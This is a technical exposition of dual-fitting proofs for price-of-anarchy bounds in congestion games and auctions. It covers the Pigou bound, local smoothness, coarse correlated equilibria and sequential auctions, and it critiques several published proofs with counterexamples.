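In the game with six roads and three players, each player has cost 5 at the bad equilibrium. With the pair (5/3, 1/3), each αᵢ is 3 and β is −3, so the dual value is 9 − 3 = 6, which equals the optimal cost. The convex relaxation gave only 5.73.

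Since the program has no gap, some dual solution attains the optimum. One such solution sets every αᵢ and γ(i, a) to zero and β to C(s*), but finding it requires knowing C(s*), and it gives no information about equilibria. The proof needs a dual solution built from the players' costs.

Nguyen concludes that duality and smoothness are the same technique for games without private information. This is true with the multipliers above, but duality can prove a better bound when each player has a separate multiplier, as in the game with two jobs on two machines.

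### One configuration for each resource

In a congestion game, the total cost is a sum over resources, so a smaller program is enough. Let z(e, T) be 1 if T is exactly the set of players who use resource e. With ten players, each resource has 1,024 such variables. For players of equal size, the program is

minimise Σ z(e, T)·|T|·cₑ(|T|)
subject to Σ z(e, T) = 1 for every e, where T runs over all sets of players,
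Σ z(e, T) over the sets T that contain i = Σ f(i, a) over the actions a that contain e, for every i and e,
Σₐ f(i, a) ≥ 1 for every player i,
and all variables non-negative.

In the earlier example with one player and n resources, splitting the player no longer lowers the total cost. Each resource now has one whole user with probability 1/n, at a cost of 1/n, instead of a load of 1/n at a cost of 1/n².

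Some gap remains because the configurations of different resources may be inconsistent. Suppose three players each choose red or blue. Each pair of players shares one red and one blue resource, and each resource costs every user its load. A player uses both of her resources of the colour she picks. Two of the three must pick the same colour, so the optimal cost is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. In the relaxation, every player can be half red and half blue, and each resource can have exactly one user, who is each member of the pair with probability 1/2. The six resources then cost 6 in total, so the gap is at least 4/3.

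The dual program is

maximise Σᵢ αᵢ + Σₑ βₑ
subject to αᵢ ≤ Σₑ γ(i, e) for every i and a, where e runs over the resources in a,
and βₑ + Σᵢ γ(i, e) ≤ |T|·cₑ(|T|) for every e and T, where i runs over the players in T.

As before, αᵢ is player i's expected cost divided by λ, and βₑ is −μ/λ times the expected total cost on e. The variable γ(i, e) is 1/λ times what player i would expect to pay on e if she used it and the others kept their actions. If e has load x at the equilibrium, she would pay at most cₑ(x + 1). The constraint for a set T of y players therefore holds if

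y·cₑ(x + 1) ≤ λ·y·cₑ(y) + μ·x·cₑ(x) for all whole numbers x and y.

For cₑ(x) = x and the pair (5/3, 1/3), this is Christodoulou and Koutsoupias's inequality, so the program proves the exact bound of 5/2. The inequality fails for some fractional loads, but the proof needs it only for whole-number loads, because T is a set of players and the equilibrium is a distribution over actual outcomes.

With weighted players, total weights replace the numbers of players, and the same steps recover the exact bound of 2.618. (The definition of a smooth resource printed in the 2017 paper leaves out the factors for weights and loads. Taken literally, it fails for every μ below 1 even when the cost equals the load, but the proof uses the correct inequality.)

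The number of configurations still doubles with each extra player, whereas the semidefinite relaxation in the previous section needs only one matrix entry for each pair of choices. *Price of Anarchy for Congestion and Scheduling Games via Vector Fitting* (2025) derives that relaxation from the first level of the Lasserre hierarchy, a standard sequence of increasingly tight relaxations.

### Nonatomic games and the Pigou bound

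For nonatomic games, cₑ(x) replaces cₑ(x + 1), as in the smoothness proof. The traffic comes in types, and type i has a total amount wᵢ and its own set of paths. Nguyen divides the traffic into small units to keep the program finite. A configuration of a resource then lists how much traffic of each type uses it. If the multiplier for each amount is proportional to that amount, the dual simplifies to

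maximise Σᵢ wᵢαᵢ + Σₑ βₑ
subject to αᵢ ≤ Σₑ γₑ for every type i and path a, where e runs over the roads in a,
and βₑ + y·γₑ ≤ y·cₑ(y) for every road e and load y.

At an equilibrium with loads xₑ, all drivers of a type have the same travel cost, and no path available to them is cheaper. Let αᵢ be this cost, and let γₑ = cₑ(xₑ). The first constraint then holds, and the best choice for βₑ is the smallest value of y·(cₑ(y) − cₑ(xₑ)). Since the travel costs add up to Σₑ xₑ·cₑ(xₑ), the dual value is

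Σₑ [y·cₑ(y) + (xₑ − y)·cₑ(xₑ)],

where y is the minimising load for each road. The equilibrium therefore costs at most ξ times the optimum, where ξ is the largest value of

x·c(x) / (y·c(y) + (x − y)·c(x))

over all cost functions c in the class and all loads x and y. This is the Pigou bound, named after the economist Arthur Pigou.

The ratio is the price of anarchy of a network in which x units of traffic choose between two parallel roads, one with cost function c and the other with constant cost c(x). Everyone taking the first road is an equilibrium, with total cost x·c(x). A planner would leave y units on the first road and send the rest over the second. So if a class of cost functions includes the constants, these two-road networks attain the bound, and larger networks can't be worse.

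For affine costs, y·(c(y) − c(x)) = a·y(y − x), which has its minimum, −ax²/4, at y = x/2. This is at least −1/4 times the road's total cost, so the dual value is at least 3/4 of the equilibrium's cost and ξ = 4/3. In Braess's network with the instant link, α is 2, and β is −1/4 on each of the two narrow roads and zero elsewhere. The dual value is 2 − 1/2 = 3/2, the optimal travel time.

The proof requires only that costs don't fall as loads rise. Earlier proofs also assumed that c is differentiable and that x·c(x) is convex. Averaging the variables extends the proof to coarse correlated equilibria, though these all have the same cost in a nonatomic game.

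Atomic games approach the same bound as the players become small. *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (2015) shows that with affine costs the price of anarchy tends to 4/3 as the number of players n grows, if the optimal total cost grows at least in proportion to n. If there is also a fixed limit on how fast costs can change with the load, the error is of order 1/n.

But drivers who learn don't always reach the equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues show that gradient descent with large steps can keep the traffic oscillating, at an average cost of 2ᵖ times the optimum when costs are polynomials of degree p. This happens, for example, when all drivers keep switching together between two identical roads with cost xᵖ. One unit of traffic on a single road costs 1, while an even split costs 2·(1/2)ᵖ⁺¹ = 2⁻ᵖ. A driver who stayed on one road would have it to herself half the time, so regret doesn't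 vanish and the Pigou bound doesn't apply.

### Comparing with a planner who has more traffic

The Pigou bound can be arbitrarily large when costs rise steeply. Suppose one unit of traffic chooses between a road with cost xᵖ and a road that always costs 1. Everyone takes the first road at equilibrium, for a total cost of 1. When p is large, moving a small fraction of the traffic to the second road reduces the total almost to zero.

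A different comparison gives a guarantee for all non-decreasing costs. It compares the equilibrium with the best routing of 1 + r times as much traffic, a technique called resource augmentation. The amounts wᵢ appear in the dual objective but not in its constraints, so the dual solution for the original game is still feasible. Its value is now

(1 + r)·C + Σₑ βₑ,

where C is the equilibrium's cost. Each βₑ is at least −xₑ·cₑ(xₑ). If y ≤ xₑ, the product y·cₑ(xₑ) is at most xₑ·cₑ(xₑ), and if y is larger, y·(cₑ(y) − cₑ(xₑ)) isn't negative. The dual value is therefore at least r·C, so the equilibrium costs at most 1/r times the optimum for the larger amount of traffic.

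With r = 1, this is Roughgarden and Tardos's theorem that selfish routing costs no more than the optimal routing of twice the traffic. The two-road example shows that no better bound is possible for any r. With 1 + r units of traffic, the planner can send almost one unit over the first road at little cost, and the remaining r units cost about r.

If the Pigou bound ξ is finite, then Σₑ βₑ is at least −(1 − 1/ξ)·C, and the factor 1/r improves to 1/(r + 1/ξ). For affine costs this is 1/(r + 3/4), so the optimum with 25% more traffic costs at least as much as the equilibrium with the original traffic.

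### Splittable games and local smoothness

In a splittable game, each player divides her traffic among paths, as a freight company with many trucks would. On a given resource, let xᵢ be player i's traffic at the equilibrium and x the total, and let yᵢ and y be the corresponding amounts at the optimum. Player i's cost on the resource is xᵢ·c(x). Sending slightly more traffic over it raises this cost by c(x) + xᵢ·c′(x) per unit, because the extra traffic also slows down the traffic she already has there.

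An ordinary smoothness argument considers a full switch from xᵢ to yᵢ. Roughgarden and Schoppmann (2015), in *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games*, consider only a tiny shift in that direction. At a pure equilibrium the shift can't lower her cost, so

Σₑ (yᵢ − xᵢ)·(c(x) + xᵢ·c′(x)) ≥ 0.

Adding these inequalities over all players gives

C ≤ Σₑ [y·c(x) + Σᵢ xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ)·c′(x)].

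The price of anarchy is therefore at most λ/(1 − μ) if every cost function satisfies

y·c(x) + Σᵢ xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ)·c′(x) ≤ λ·y·c(y) + μ·x·c(x)

for all non-negative xᵢ and yᵢ. A player's cost is convex in her own traffic, so a full switch costs at least as much as the slope predicts. The local inequality is therefore easier to satisfy than the ordinary one and can give better bounds.

For affine costs, the pair (λ, μ) = (1, 1/3) satisfies the inequality. Each term xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) is at most yᵢ²/4, so their sum is at most y²/4. Since (3y/2 − x)² ≥ 0, we also have xy ≤ (3/4)y² + (1/3)x². Adding these two bounds gives the inequality for c(x) = x, and constant costs satisfy it because λ = 1. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 1/(1 − 1/3) = 3/2.

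Roughgarden and Schoppmann's examples show that the best local bound is exact for every class of cost functions that is closed under scaling, meaning that if it contains c(x), it also contains a·c(bx) for all positive a and b. Polynomials with non-negative coefficients are such a class:

| Degree | Nonatomic | Splittable | Atomic, equal sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.626 | 2.549 | 9.583 |
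| 3 | 1.896 | 5.063 | 41.54 |
| 4 | 2.151 | 11.09 | about 268 |

### The gap for coarse correlated equilibria

Local smoothness bounds extend to correlated equilibria. A player who hears her recommendation xᵢ can move a small part of that traffic towards yᵢ, so the inequality for small shifts holds on average. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, she compares her average cost only with what she would pay on average by switching to a fixed strategy. A small shift from a random xᵢ gives a strategy that varies with xᵢ, so the inequality can fail.

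Roughgarden and Schoppmann left open whether the bounds also hold for coarse correlated equilibria, and Nguyen states a theorem that they do. The proof uses the inequality above, which Nguyen calls dual smoothness, and a dual solution in which γ(i, e) is 1/λ times the expected marginal cost E[c(x) + xᵢ·c′(x)]. Nguyen sets αᵢ to the marginal cost of a path that player i uses and states that the constraint on αᵢ is the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium. The proof then computes the dual value as if each unit of traffic contributed its own marginal cost, which is correct for a pure equilibrium but not when a player's traffic varies together with her marginal cost.

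The theorem itself can fail when the number of players is fixed, as a small game shows. Two players each send one unit of traffic over roads A and B, which both have cost x³. Each player can also add a pointless detour, which adds 0.75 per unit to her own cost and doesn't affect the other player. A coin toss assigns all of one player's traffic to A and all of the other's to B, and both take the detour. Each player's cost is then 1 + 0.75 = 1.75.

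The best fixed strategy is to skip the detour and split the traffic evenly between the two roads. The other player is always on one of them, so the loads are 1.5 and 0.5, and the cost is (1.5³ + 0.5³)/2 = 1.75. Neither player gains by switching to a fixed strategy, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Its total cost is 3.5 and the optimal total cost is 2, so the ratio is 1.75.

For two players, both the cubic and the constant costs satisfy the dual smoothness inequality with λ = 1.15 and μ = 0.31. (With x scaled to 1, the left side for the cubic is at most (3/8)y² + (5/2)y − 3/2 for y up to 2 and 4y − 3 for larger y, and neither exceeds 1.15y⁴ + 0.31.) The theorem would therefore give a bound of 1.15/0.69 ≈ 1.67, which is below 1.75.

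The marginal costs show the error. When a player is on road A, her marginal cost there is 1 + 3 = 4, and when she is on road B, the marginal cost of A is 1. The constraint limits αᵢ to their average, 2.5, divided by λ, but the calculated dual value includes 4 for the road and 0.75 for the detour.

If the inequality must hold for any number of players, the bound for cubic costs is 5.063. This example doesn't contradict that bound, but the proof doesn't establish it either, so the question appears to be open for costs steeper than affine.

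For affine costs, a separate argument shows that the bound of 3/2 does hold. Suppose each player considers always playing her average traffic. Since costs are affine, the coarse correlated conditions for these deviations add up to

Σₑ aₑ·E[xₑ²] ≤ Σₑ aₑ·E[xₑ]².

This is possible only if the load is constant on every road with aₑ > 0. The total cost is then the same as if everyone always played their average traffic, and the coarse correlated conditions imply that these averages form a pure equilibrium.

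The bounds also cover players who learn by projected gradient descent, even for steeper costs. By the results in *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games*, such players have no long-run regret against small shifts towards a fixed target if they all use the same suitable step sizes. When the target is the optimum, this no-regret condition is the inequality that coarse correlated equilibria can violate. In the example, gradient descent would make players use the detour less, because it only adds to their cost. Vanishing regret alone doesn't rule out using the detour, and Piliouras and colleagues construct no-regret algorithms that converge to equilibria made up entirely of strictly dominated strategies.

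### Do programs with equilibrium constraints have integrality gaps?

The programs of Nadav and Roughgarden and of Bilò include the equilibrium conditions as constraints. Nguyen argues, in both the preprint and the published version (2019) of his paper, that this approach runs into integrality gaps for pure equilibria when the objective is non-linear or non-convex.

He is right about the pure equilibria of one fixed game. A pure equilibrium puts probability 1 on a single outcome, but Nadav and Roughgarden's program lets the probability be spread over several outcomes. In the game with four players and six resources, the program can't prove a bound below 3/2, although every pure equilibrium is optimal. A configuration program with the multipliers above has the same limit, because its bound also covers every coarse correlated equilibrium.

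The objection doesn't apply to correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, which are already distributions over outcomes. The cost of each outcome is a known number in the program, so the objective is linear in the probabilities no matter how steep the cost functions are. By strong duality, the best certificate gives an exact bound.

It also doesn't apply to Bilò's worst-case bounds, even though they concern pure equilibria. The variables in his programs are cost coefficients, which can be any non-negative numbers, so there is nothing to round. A term such as x³ is a constant in these programs. For the model with one resource for each pair of player sets, Bilò proved that the optimal value exactly equals the worst ratio at a pure equilibrium.

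This equality holds only if the class contains every game the model can produce. Requiring every player to choose one resource from the same list excludes most of those games. The program for general affine costs still gives a bound of 5/2 for this smaller class, although pure equilibria in these games cost at most 4/3 of the optimum.

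## Dual fitting for auctions with private information and sequential sales

The configuration programs above assume that the planner knows the whole game. In most auctions, the best allocation depends on values that only the bidders know. Nguyen extended dual fitting to this case, which Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos had raised as an open question about Kulkarni and Mirrokni's method. Nguyen also applied dual fitting to auctions that sell items one after another, where bidders learn about each other during the sale.

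### A program for average welfare

A seller offers several items. Bidder i's valuation vᵢ gives a value vᵢ(S) for every bundle S of items. It has probability fᵢ(vᵢ), independently of the other bidders' valuations. Let x(i, S, vᵢ) be the probability that the planner gives her exactly the bundle S when her valuation is vᵢ. In a slightly simplified form, the program is

maximise Σ fᵢ(vᵢ)·vᵢ(S)·x(i, S, vᵢ)
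subject to Σ x(i, S, vᵢ) ≤ 1 for every i and vᵢ, where S runs over all bundles,
Σ fᵢ(vᵢ)·x(i, S, vᵢ) ≤ 1 for every item j, where the sum runs over all bidders, valuations and bundles that contain j,
and all variables non-negative.

This is a relaxation because the planner has to respect the supply of each item only on average. Suppose two bidders each independently value a single item at 1 or 0 with equal probability. The average number of bidders with value 1 is 1, so the planner can give the item to every such bidder, and the program's value is 1. The true optimum is 3/4, since both values are zero a quarter of the time. With n bidders who each have value 1 with probability 1/n, the program's value is still 1, but the true optimum approaches 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 as n grows. A proof that uses this program therefore can't give a guarantee above 0.632, although the exact guarantee for a first-price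 auction of one item is 0.865.

After rescaling, the dual is

minimise Σ fᵢ(vᵢ)·αᵢ(vᵢ) + Σⱼ βⱼ
subject to αᵢ(vᵢ) + Σⱼ βⱼ ≥ vᵢ(S) for every i, vᵢ and S, where j runs over the items in S,
and all variables non-negative.

We can read βⱼ as a price for item j. The constraint then requires αᵢ(vᵢ) to be at least bidder i's utility from buying any bundle at these prices. Every feasible dual solution gives an upper bound on the expected optimal welfare.

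### The smoothness inequality in the dual

At a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, let Uᵢ(vᵢ) be bidder i's expected utility and pⱼ the expected highest bid on item j. Suppose that for every bundle S she has a deviation that earns her at least

λ·vᵢ(S) − μ·Σⱼ pⱼ, where j runs over the items in S.

Her equilibrium utility is at least this much. Dividing by λ gives the dual constraint, with αᵢ(vᵢ) = Uᵢ(vᵢ)/λ and βⱼ = μpⱼ/λ. If we add up the inequalities before dividing, for the bundles in an optimal allocation, the right side is λ·OPT minus μ times the expected total of the highest bids. In a first-price auction this total is the revenue, so the sum is the auction smoothness inequality, averaged over the equilibrium bids.

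The dual value is then the expected total utility plus μ times the expected revenue, all divided by λ. This is at most max{1, μ}/λ times the equilibrium welfare, which gives the same guarantee as before.

As in the smoothness proof, valuations must be independent. Here this is because βⱼ can't vary with vᵢ, so the same expected prices must apply to all of a bidder's possible valuations.

Requiring a deviation for each bidder and each bundle is stronger than requiring one inequality for the sum. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015) use a similar condition in *Learning in Auctions* and note that it holds for almost all auctions analysed through smoothness.

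Nguyen derives the smoothness bound from a version of the earlier program with one variable for each outcome. The program's dual constraints are again smoothness inequalities, but they must hold for every list of actions, while auction smoothness requires only that each bidder have one suitable deviation. Suppose a lone bidder wins an item worth 1 by bidding zero in a first-price auction. Revenue is zero, and deviating to a bid of 1 would earn her nothing, so the constraint for that bid would require 0 ≥ λ. The program with bundles avoids this problem because the proof can choose a suitable deviation for each bundle.

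### Bidders with subadditive valuations

If a valuation is a maximum of additive functions, a bidder who wants S can pick the additive function that gives vᵢ(S) and use it to bid on each item separately. The earlier subadditive example, in which any one or two of three items are worth 1 and all three are worth 2, has no such function for the full set. An additive function that never exceeds this valuation gives each pair at most 1, so it gives all three items at most 3/2. With more items, the shortfall can grow to a logarithmic factor, so smoothness proofs that rely on additive functions give only a logarithmic guarantee.

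*Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (Feldman, Fu and colleagues, 2012) gives a deviation that avoids additive functions. Let p list the highest competing bid on each item in S. The bidder knows the distribution of p at equilibrium, but not the actual bids. She draws a fresh list q from the same distribution and bids q, plus a tiny amount to win ties.

1. She wins the items on which q is at least p. If the two lists traded places, she would win the items on which p is at least q.
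2. Together these two sets cover S, so by subadditivity their values add up to at least vᵢ(S).
3. Since p and q are independent draws from the same distribution, both sets have the same expected value. She therefore wins items worth at least vᵢ(S)/2 on average.
4. She pays at most the sum of her bids, which on average equals the sum of the competing bids.

Her expected utility is therefore at least vᵢ(S)/2 − Σⱼ pⱼ, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1. Setting αᵢ(vᵢ) = 2Uᵢ(vᵢ) and βⱼ = 2pⱼ gives a feasible dual solution whose value is at most twice the equilibrium welfare. Equilibrium welfare in simultaneous first-price auctions is thus at least half the optimum. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (2013) shows that this bound is tight, even for mixed Nash equilibria with known values.

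The bidder has to draw the bids on all items together, because competing bids on different items may be correlated and step 3 works only if the two lists are interchangeable. The deviation also depends on how the others bid at this equilibrium. In a smoothness proof, the deviation must work against any bids, whereas a dual solution only has to be feasible for the equilibrium we build it from.

In the original proof, a bidder also imagines valuations for her rivals and aims for the bundle she would get in the optimal allocation for those valuations. The linear program makes this step unnecessary because its dual constraints cover every bundle.

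### Second-price auctions and correlated values

For second-price auctions, the proof assumes that bidders don't overbid, so the deviation must not involve overbidding either. Feldman and colleagues adjust each draw q by finding a largest set T of items on which the bids add up to at least the value of T. The bidder bids zero on T and keeps the other bids. No remaining set of items can have bids that exceed its value, because otherwise T could have been larger. When the analysis applies the same adjustment to the competing bids, she loses at most the value of the removed items, and the bids on those items already add up to at least that value. The bound on her utility therefore stays the same.

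In second-price auctions, the guarantee falls to 1/4 because winners don't pay their own bids. In a first-price auction, the bidders' utilities and the highest bids add up to exactly the welfare. In a second-price auction, we know only that total utility and the total of the highest bids are each at most the welfare, so the dual value can be four times the welfare. If bidders may bid up to r times their values, Nguyen's version of the argument gives a guarantee of 1/(2(1 + r)).

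These papers do not determine the exact fraction, but it is below 1/2. In an example by Feldman and colleagues, two bidders each have three home items, which they value at 0.06, 0.06 and 0.85 in a random order. Each bidder values the other's three home items at 2 together and at 1 if any are missing, and her total value is the larger of her values for the two groups. At the equilibrium, both bid their true values on their own home items and zero on the rest. Total welfare is then 1.94, while giving each bidder the other's home items would yield 4.

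Each bidder would like to win the other group, which would cost only 0.97. But she doesn't know which item has the high bid, so to be sure of winning she would have to bid 0.85 on each of the three. These bids total 2.55 for a bundle worth 2, which the no-overbidding rule forbids.

Independent valuations are essential in both formats. If valuations are correlated, the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare can grow at least in proportion to n^(1/6), where n is the number of bidders.

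### Learning without envy

Guarantees for coarse correlated equilibria cover bidders whose regret vanishes, but achieving vanishing regret may be computationally very hard. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis prove that no efficient algorithm achieves vanishing regret at a polynomial rate in simultaneous second-price auctions, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. This is true even for a bidder who wants only one item and values all the items equally.

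The difficulty comes from choosing the best fixed bids in hindsight. Suppose each item was either cheap or prohibitively expensive in each past round, so a moderate bid wins it only in the rounds when it was cheap. The bidder wants at least one item in every round but also pays for any extra ones. In the hard cases, she has to cover all the rounds with as few items as possible, which is the set cover problem.

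Daskalakis and Syrgkanis therefore propose a weaker requirement, called no-envy learning. Over T rounds, the bidder's average utility must be at least

v(S) − Σⱼ θⱼ − ε(T) for every bundle S, where j runs over the items in S.

Here θⱼ is the average highest competing bid on item j, and ε(T) tends to zero. The bidder compares herself with someone who bought the same bundle S in every round, even when it was expensive. A bidder without regret in second-price auctions also satisfies this condition, because she could have won S every time by bidding very high on its items and zero on the rest.

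For valuations that are maxima of additive functions, a bidder can meet the requirement if she can efficiently find the best bundle at given prices. In each round, the algorithm adds one random list of prices to the history and picks the bundle S that would have been best at the resulting average prices. The random list keeps the choice from changing too abruptly. The bidder then finds the additive function that gives v(S) and bids aⱼ, its value for item j, on each item j in S. She wins only items that cost less than aⱼ, so she earns at least v(S) minus the total price of S. She never overbids, and ε(T) shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

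The no-envy condition is a dual constraint. Setting αᵢ to bidder i's average utility plus ε(T), and βⱼ to the average highest bid on item j, therefore gives a feasible dual solution, and no further deviation needs to be considered. If nobody overbids, the sum of the average utilities and the sum of the average highest bids are each at most the average welfare, so the average welfare is at least half the optimum, minus an error that vanishes as T grows.

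This argument works for any valuations, since only the algorithm depends on their special form. For coverage valuations, in which each item meets some of a bidder's needs and meeting a need twice adds nothing, Daskalakis and Syrgkanis give an algorithm that does not need an oracle to find the best bundle. The algorithm meets a weaker version of the condition, with (1 − 1/e)·v(S) in place of v(S), which lowers the guarantee to about 32%.

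### Advertising slots sold one by one

In sponsored search, advertisers compete for slots on a page of search results. Slot j receives cⱼ clicks, with c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ …, and bidder i values each click at vᵢ. (Nguyen also lets some advertisements attract more clicks than others, which only rescales the values.) The seller auctions the slots one at a time, best first, and each winner pays the second-highest bid for each click. Each bidder can win at most one slot, and nobody bids more than her value. The solution concept is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which bidders update their beliefs after each sale and bid optimally at every stage.

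Since each bidder gets at most one slot, the dual needs only one constraint for each bidder, valuation and slot:

αᵢ(vᵢ) + βⱼ ≥ cⱼvᵢ.

Nguyen sets αᵢ(vᵢ) to the expected value, not the utility, of the slot that bidder i wins at the equilibrium. The variable βⱼ is cⱼ times the expected highest bid on slot j by the bidders still competing, leaving out whichever single bidder makes this expectation largest.

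To check the constraint for slot j, suppose bidder i follows her equilibrium plan until that slot comes up. If she still has no slot, she bids vᵢ. There are three cases:

- **She wins slot j or a better one at the equilibrium.** Her slot is then worth at least cⱼvᵢ to her.
- **She doesn't, and the highest competing bid on slot j is at least vᵢ.** This bid alone, multiplied by cⱼ, covers cⱼvᵢ.
- **She doesn't, and the highest competing bid b is below vᵢ.** The deviation wins the slot and earns cⱼ(vᵢ − b). Adding cⱼb gives cⱼvᵢ.

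Since the deviation can't raise her average utility, and her value at the equilibrium is at least her utility, averaging over the three cases gives the constraint. The variables αᵢ add up to the equilibrium welfare, and since nobody overbids, the βⱼ add up to at most the same amount. The equilibrium welfare is therefore at least half the optimum.

For example, suppose two slots receive 10 and 6 clicks, and two bidders value each click at 10 and 8, respectively. The loser of the first slot gets the second for free. The first bidder would pay up to 100 − 60 = 40 for the first slot, or 4 per click, and the second would pay up to 80 − 48 = 32, or 3.2 per click, so the first bidder wins. The second bidder's constraint for the first slot holds because 48 + 40 = 88 is more than 80.

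Nguyen compares the ratio of 2 with the bound of 2.927 that Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved for selling all the slots at once in a generalised second-price auction. Both are upper bounds, so they don't show that sequential sales are more efficient. The bound of 2.927 also holds when values are correlated.

Nguyen's proof has a gap when values are private. It treats the competing bids on slot j as independent of bidder i's value. In a sequential auction, those bids can depend on earlier results, which depend on her bids and therefore on her value. A single βⱼ may then be too small for some of her values. The proof is sound when the bidders know each other's values, including at mixed equilibria.

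### Matching markets

In a matching market, bidders have unit demand, meaning that a bidder who wins several items values only the best one. Bidders can rank the items differently. *Sequential Auctions and Externalities* (Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2011) studies sequential first-price auctions for such bidders when values are known.

Suppose that at a pure equilibrium, the best item bidder i wins is worth less to her than item j, which she gets in the optimum. She could follow her plan until j comes up, bid slightly more than its price pⱼ, and then drop out. Since this can't increase her utility, her equilibrium value plus pⱼ must be at least her value for j. Summing over bidders, the optimum is at most the equilibrium welfare plus the revenue, so the equilibrium achieves at least 1/2 of the optimal welfare. The worst known example in the paper achieves 2/3.

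At a mixed equilibrium, the bidder can't be sure of the price. If she bids twice the expected price, she wins at least half the time, which gives a guarantee of 1/4. In a second-price auction this uncertainty doesn't matter, because if she bids her value, she wins whenever the price is lower and pays only that price.

*Bayesian Sequential Auctions* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) extends the analysis to private values and shows the new difficulties in an example with two items and three bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1]. Bidders a and b would take either item, while c wants only the second. In the first round, a bidder with value v bids 1 − ln(1 + v)/v. At v = 1 this is about 0.31, compared with 0.5 in a single auction. The result reveals that the loser's value is below the winner's, while c's value could still be anything up to 1. The loser and c therefore bid differently for the second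 item, and the one with the lower value sometimes wins, whereas the same auction is efficient when values are known.

Early bids can also make later bids correlated, even if values are independent. Syrgkanis and Tardos deal with this through a bluff, in which a bidder imitates the equilibrium behaviour of a randomly drawn type until the item she wants comes up. Her rivals' bids on that item then don't depend on her true value. This gives a price-of-anarchy bound of 2e/(e − 1) ≈ 3.16, which guarantees about 32% of the optimal welfare. They asked whether private information makes the worst case worse than 2.

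Nguyen claims a ratio of 2, with a proof that again uses equilibrium values and expected competing bids as dual variables. But this solution isn't always feasible. Suppose two bidders each value a single item at 1 or 0 with equal probability. At the equilibrium, a bidder with value 1 draws her bid b from the cumulative distribution b/(1 − b) on the interval from 0 to 1/2. She wins with probability 3/4, and her rival's expected bid is (1 − ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.153. The dual constraint requires these two numbers to sum to at least 1, but they sum to about 0.903.

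The proof assumes that a bidder can top the winning bid whenever it is low, but she has to choose her bid before she sees the others. The example is efficient, so it doesn't disprove the ratio of 2. But it does mean that this proof doesn't answer Syrgkanis and Tardos's question, and their 3.16 is still the bound to rely on.

### When no constant guarantee exists

Sequential auctions can lose most of the optimal welfare when bidders have diminishing returns. Paes Leme and colleagues give an example with only four bidders. *Limits of Efficiency in Sequential Auctions* shows that even a mix of additive and unit-demand bidders can cause such losses. The guarantee of 1 − 1/e that Ahunbay and Vetta proved for two buyers and identical items therefore doesn't extend to different items and more buyers.

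In the second example, the seller offers k common items Iₖ, …, I₁, then an item Y, and finally Z₁ and Z₂, all in first-price auctions. The numbers ε < δ₁ < … < δₖ are tiny.

| Bidder | Values |
|---|---|
| a (additive) | 1 + ε for each common item, 10 for Z₁ |
| b (additive) | 1 for each common item, 10 for Z₂ |
| p₀ (wants one item) | 10 − ε for Y, Z₁ or Z₂ |
| p₁ (wants one item) | δ₁ for I₁, 10 for Y |
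| pᵢ for i = 2, …, k (wants one item) | δᵢ for Iᵢ or Iᵢ₋₁ |

Bidders a and b can earn almost nothing by competing with each other for the common items. They hope instead to get Z₁ and Z₂ cheaply, which requires p₀ to buy Y first. Bidder p₀ can outbid p₁ for Y only if p₁ already owns I₁. But p₁ can win I₁ only if p₂ already owns I₂, since otherwise p₂ would outbid p₁. The same reasoning applies back to Iₖ.

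So a and b let the small bidders have every common item. If either took one, the chain would break, a and b would compete for the remaining common items at a price of about 1, and p₀ would drive up the prices of Z₁ and Z₂. The deviating bidder would gain about 1 now and lose about 10 later.

Equilibrium welfare is about 30, from Y, Z₁ and Z₂, while the optimum is about k + 30. With k = 270 common items, equilibrium welfare is only 10% of the optimum. The strategies survive repeated elimination of weakly dominated strategies, so the example doesn't rely on implausible threats.

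No choice of dual variables can prove a constant guarantee here. By weak duality, every feasible dual solution has a value of at least k + 30, but proving a guarantee of ρ requires one with a value of at most about 30/ρ. For any fixed ρ, this is impossible once k is large. The same is true for any relaxation of the planner's problem.

The dual constraint for bidder a shows what goes wrong with equilibrium prices. For the bundle of all common items and Z₁, it requires

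αₐ + Σⱼ βⱼ ≥ k(1 + ε) + 10.

But bidder a earns only about 10 at the equilibrium, and these items sell for almost nothing, so the left side doesn't grow with k. In a matching market, a deviating bidder needs only one item and can then leave. Here bidder a would need the whole bundle, and the prices of the other items rise after she wins the first. If the seller offered all the items at once, bidder b couldn't respond, so bidder a could outbid the small bidders on every common item. Simultaneous first-price auctions therefore keep their guarantee of 1 − 1/e for these valuations.

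Paes Leme and colleagues also prove that if the optimal welfare is at most γ times the best welfare possible when each bidder gets at most one item, a pure equilibrium achieves at least 1/(2γ) of the optimum. In the example, γ is about (k + 30)/30, so this guarantee weakens as k grows.

The sources disagree about sequential auctions with additive bidders. Paes Leme and colleagues state that the first-price version is always efficient, and that the second-price version can have unbounded efficiency loss. *Optimistic-Conservative Bidding in Sequential Auctions* (2015) reports a price of anarchy that grows linearly with the number of items, even when the items are identical. The two papers may allow different equilibria. If a bidder may bid above her value in a round she expects to lose, she can threaten to raise the price in later rounds, and such threats can support inefficient outcomes.
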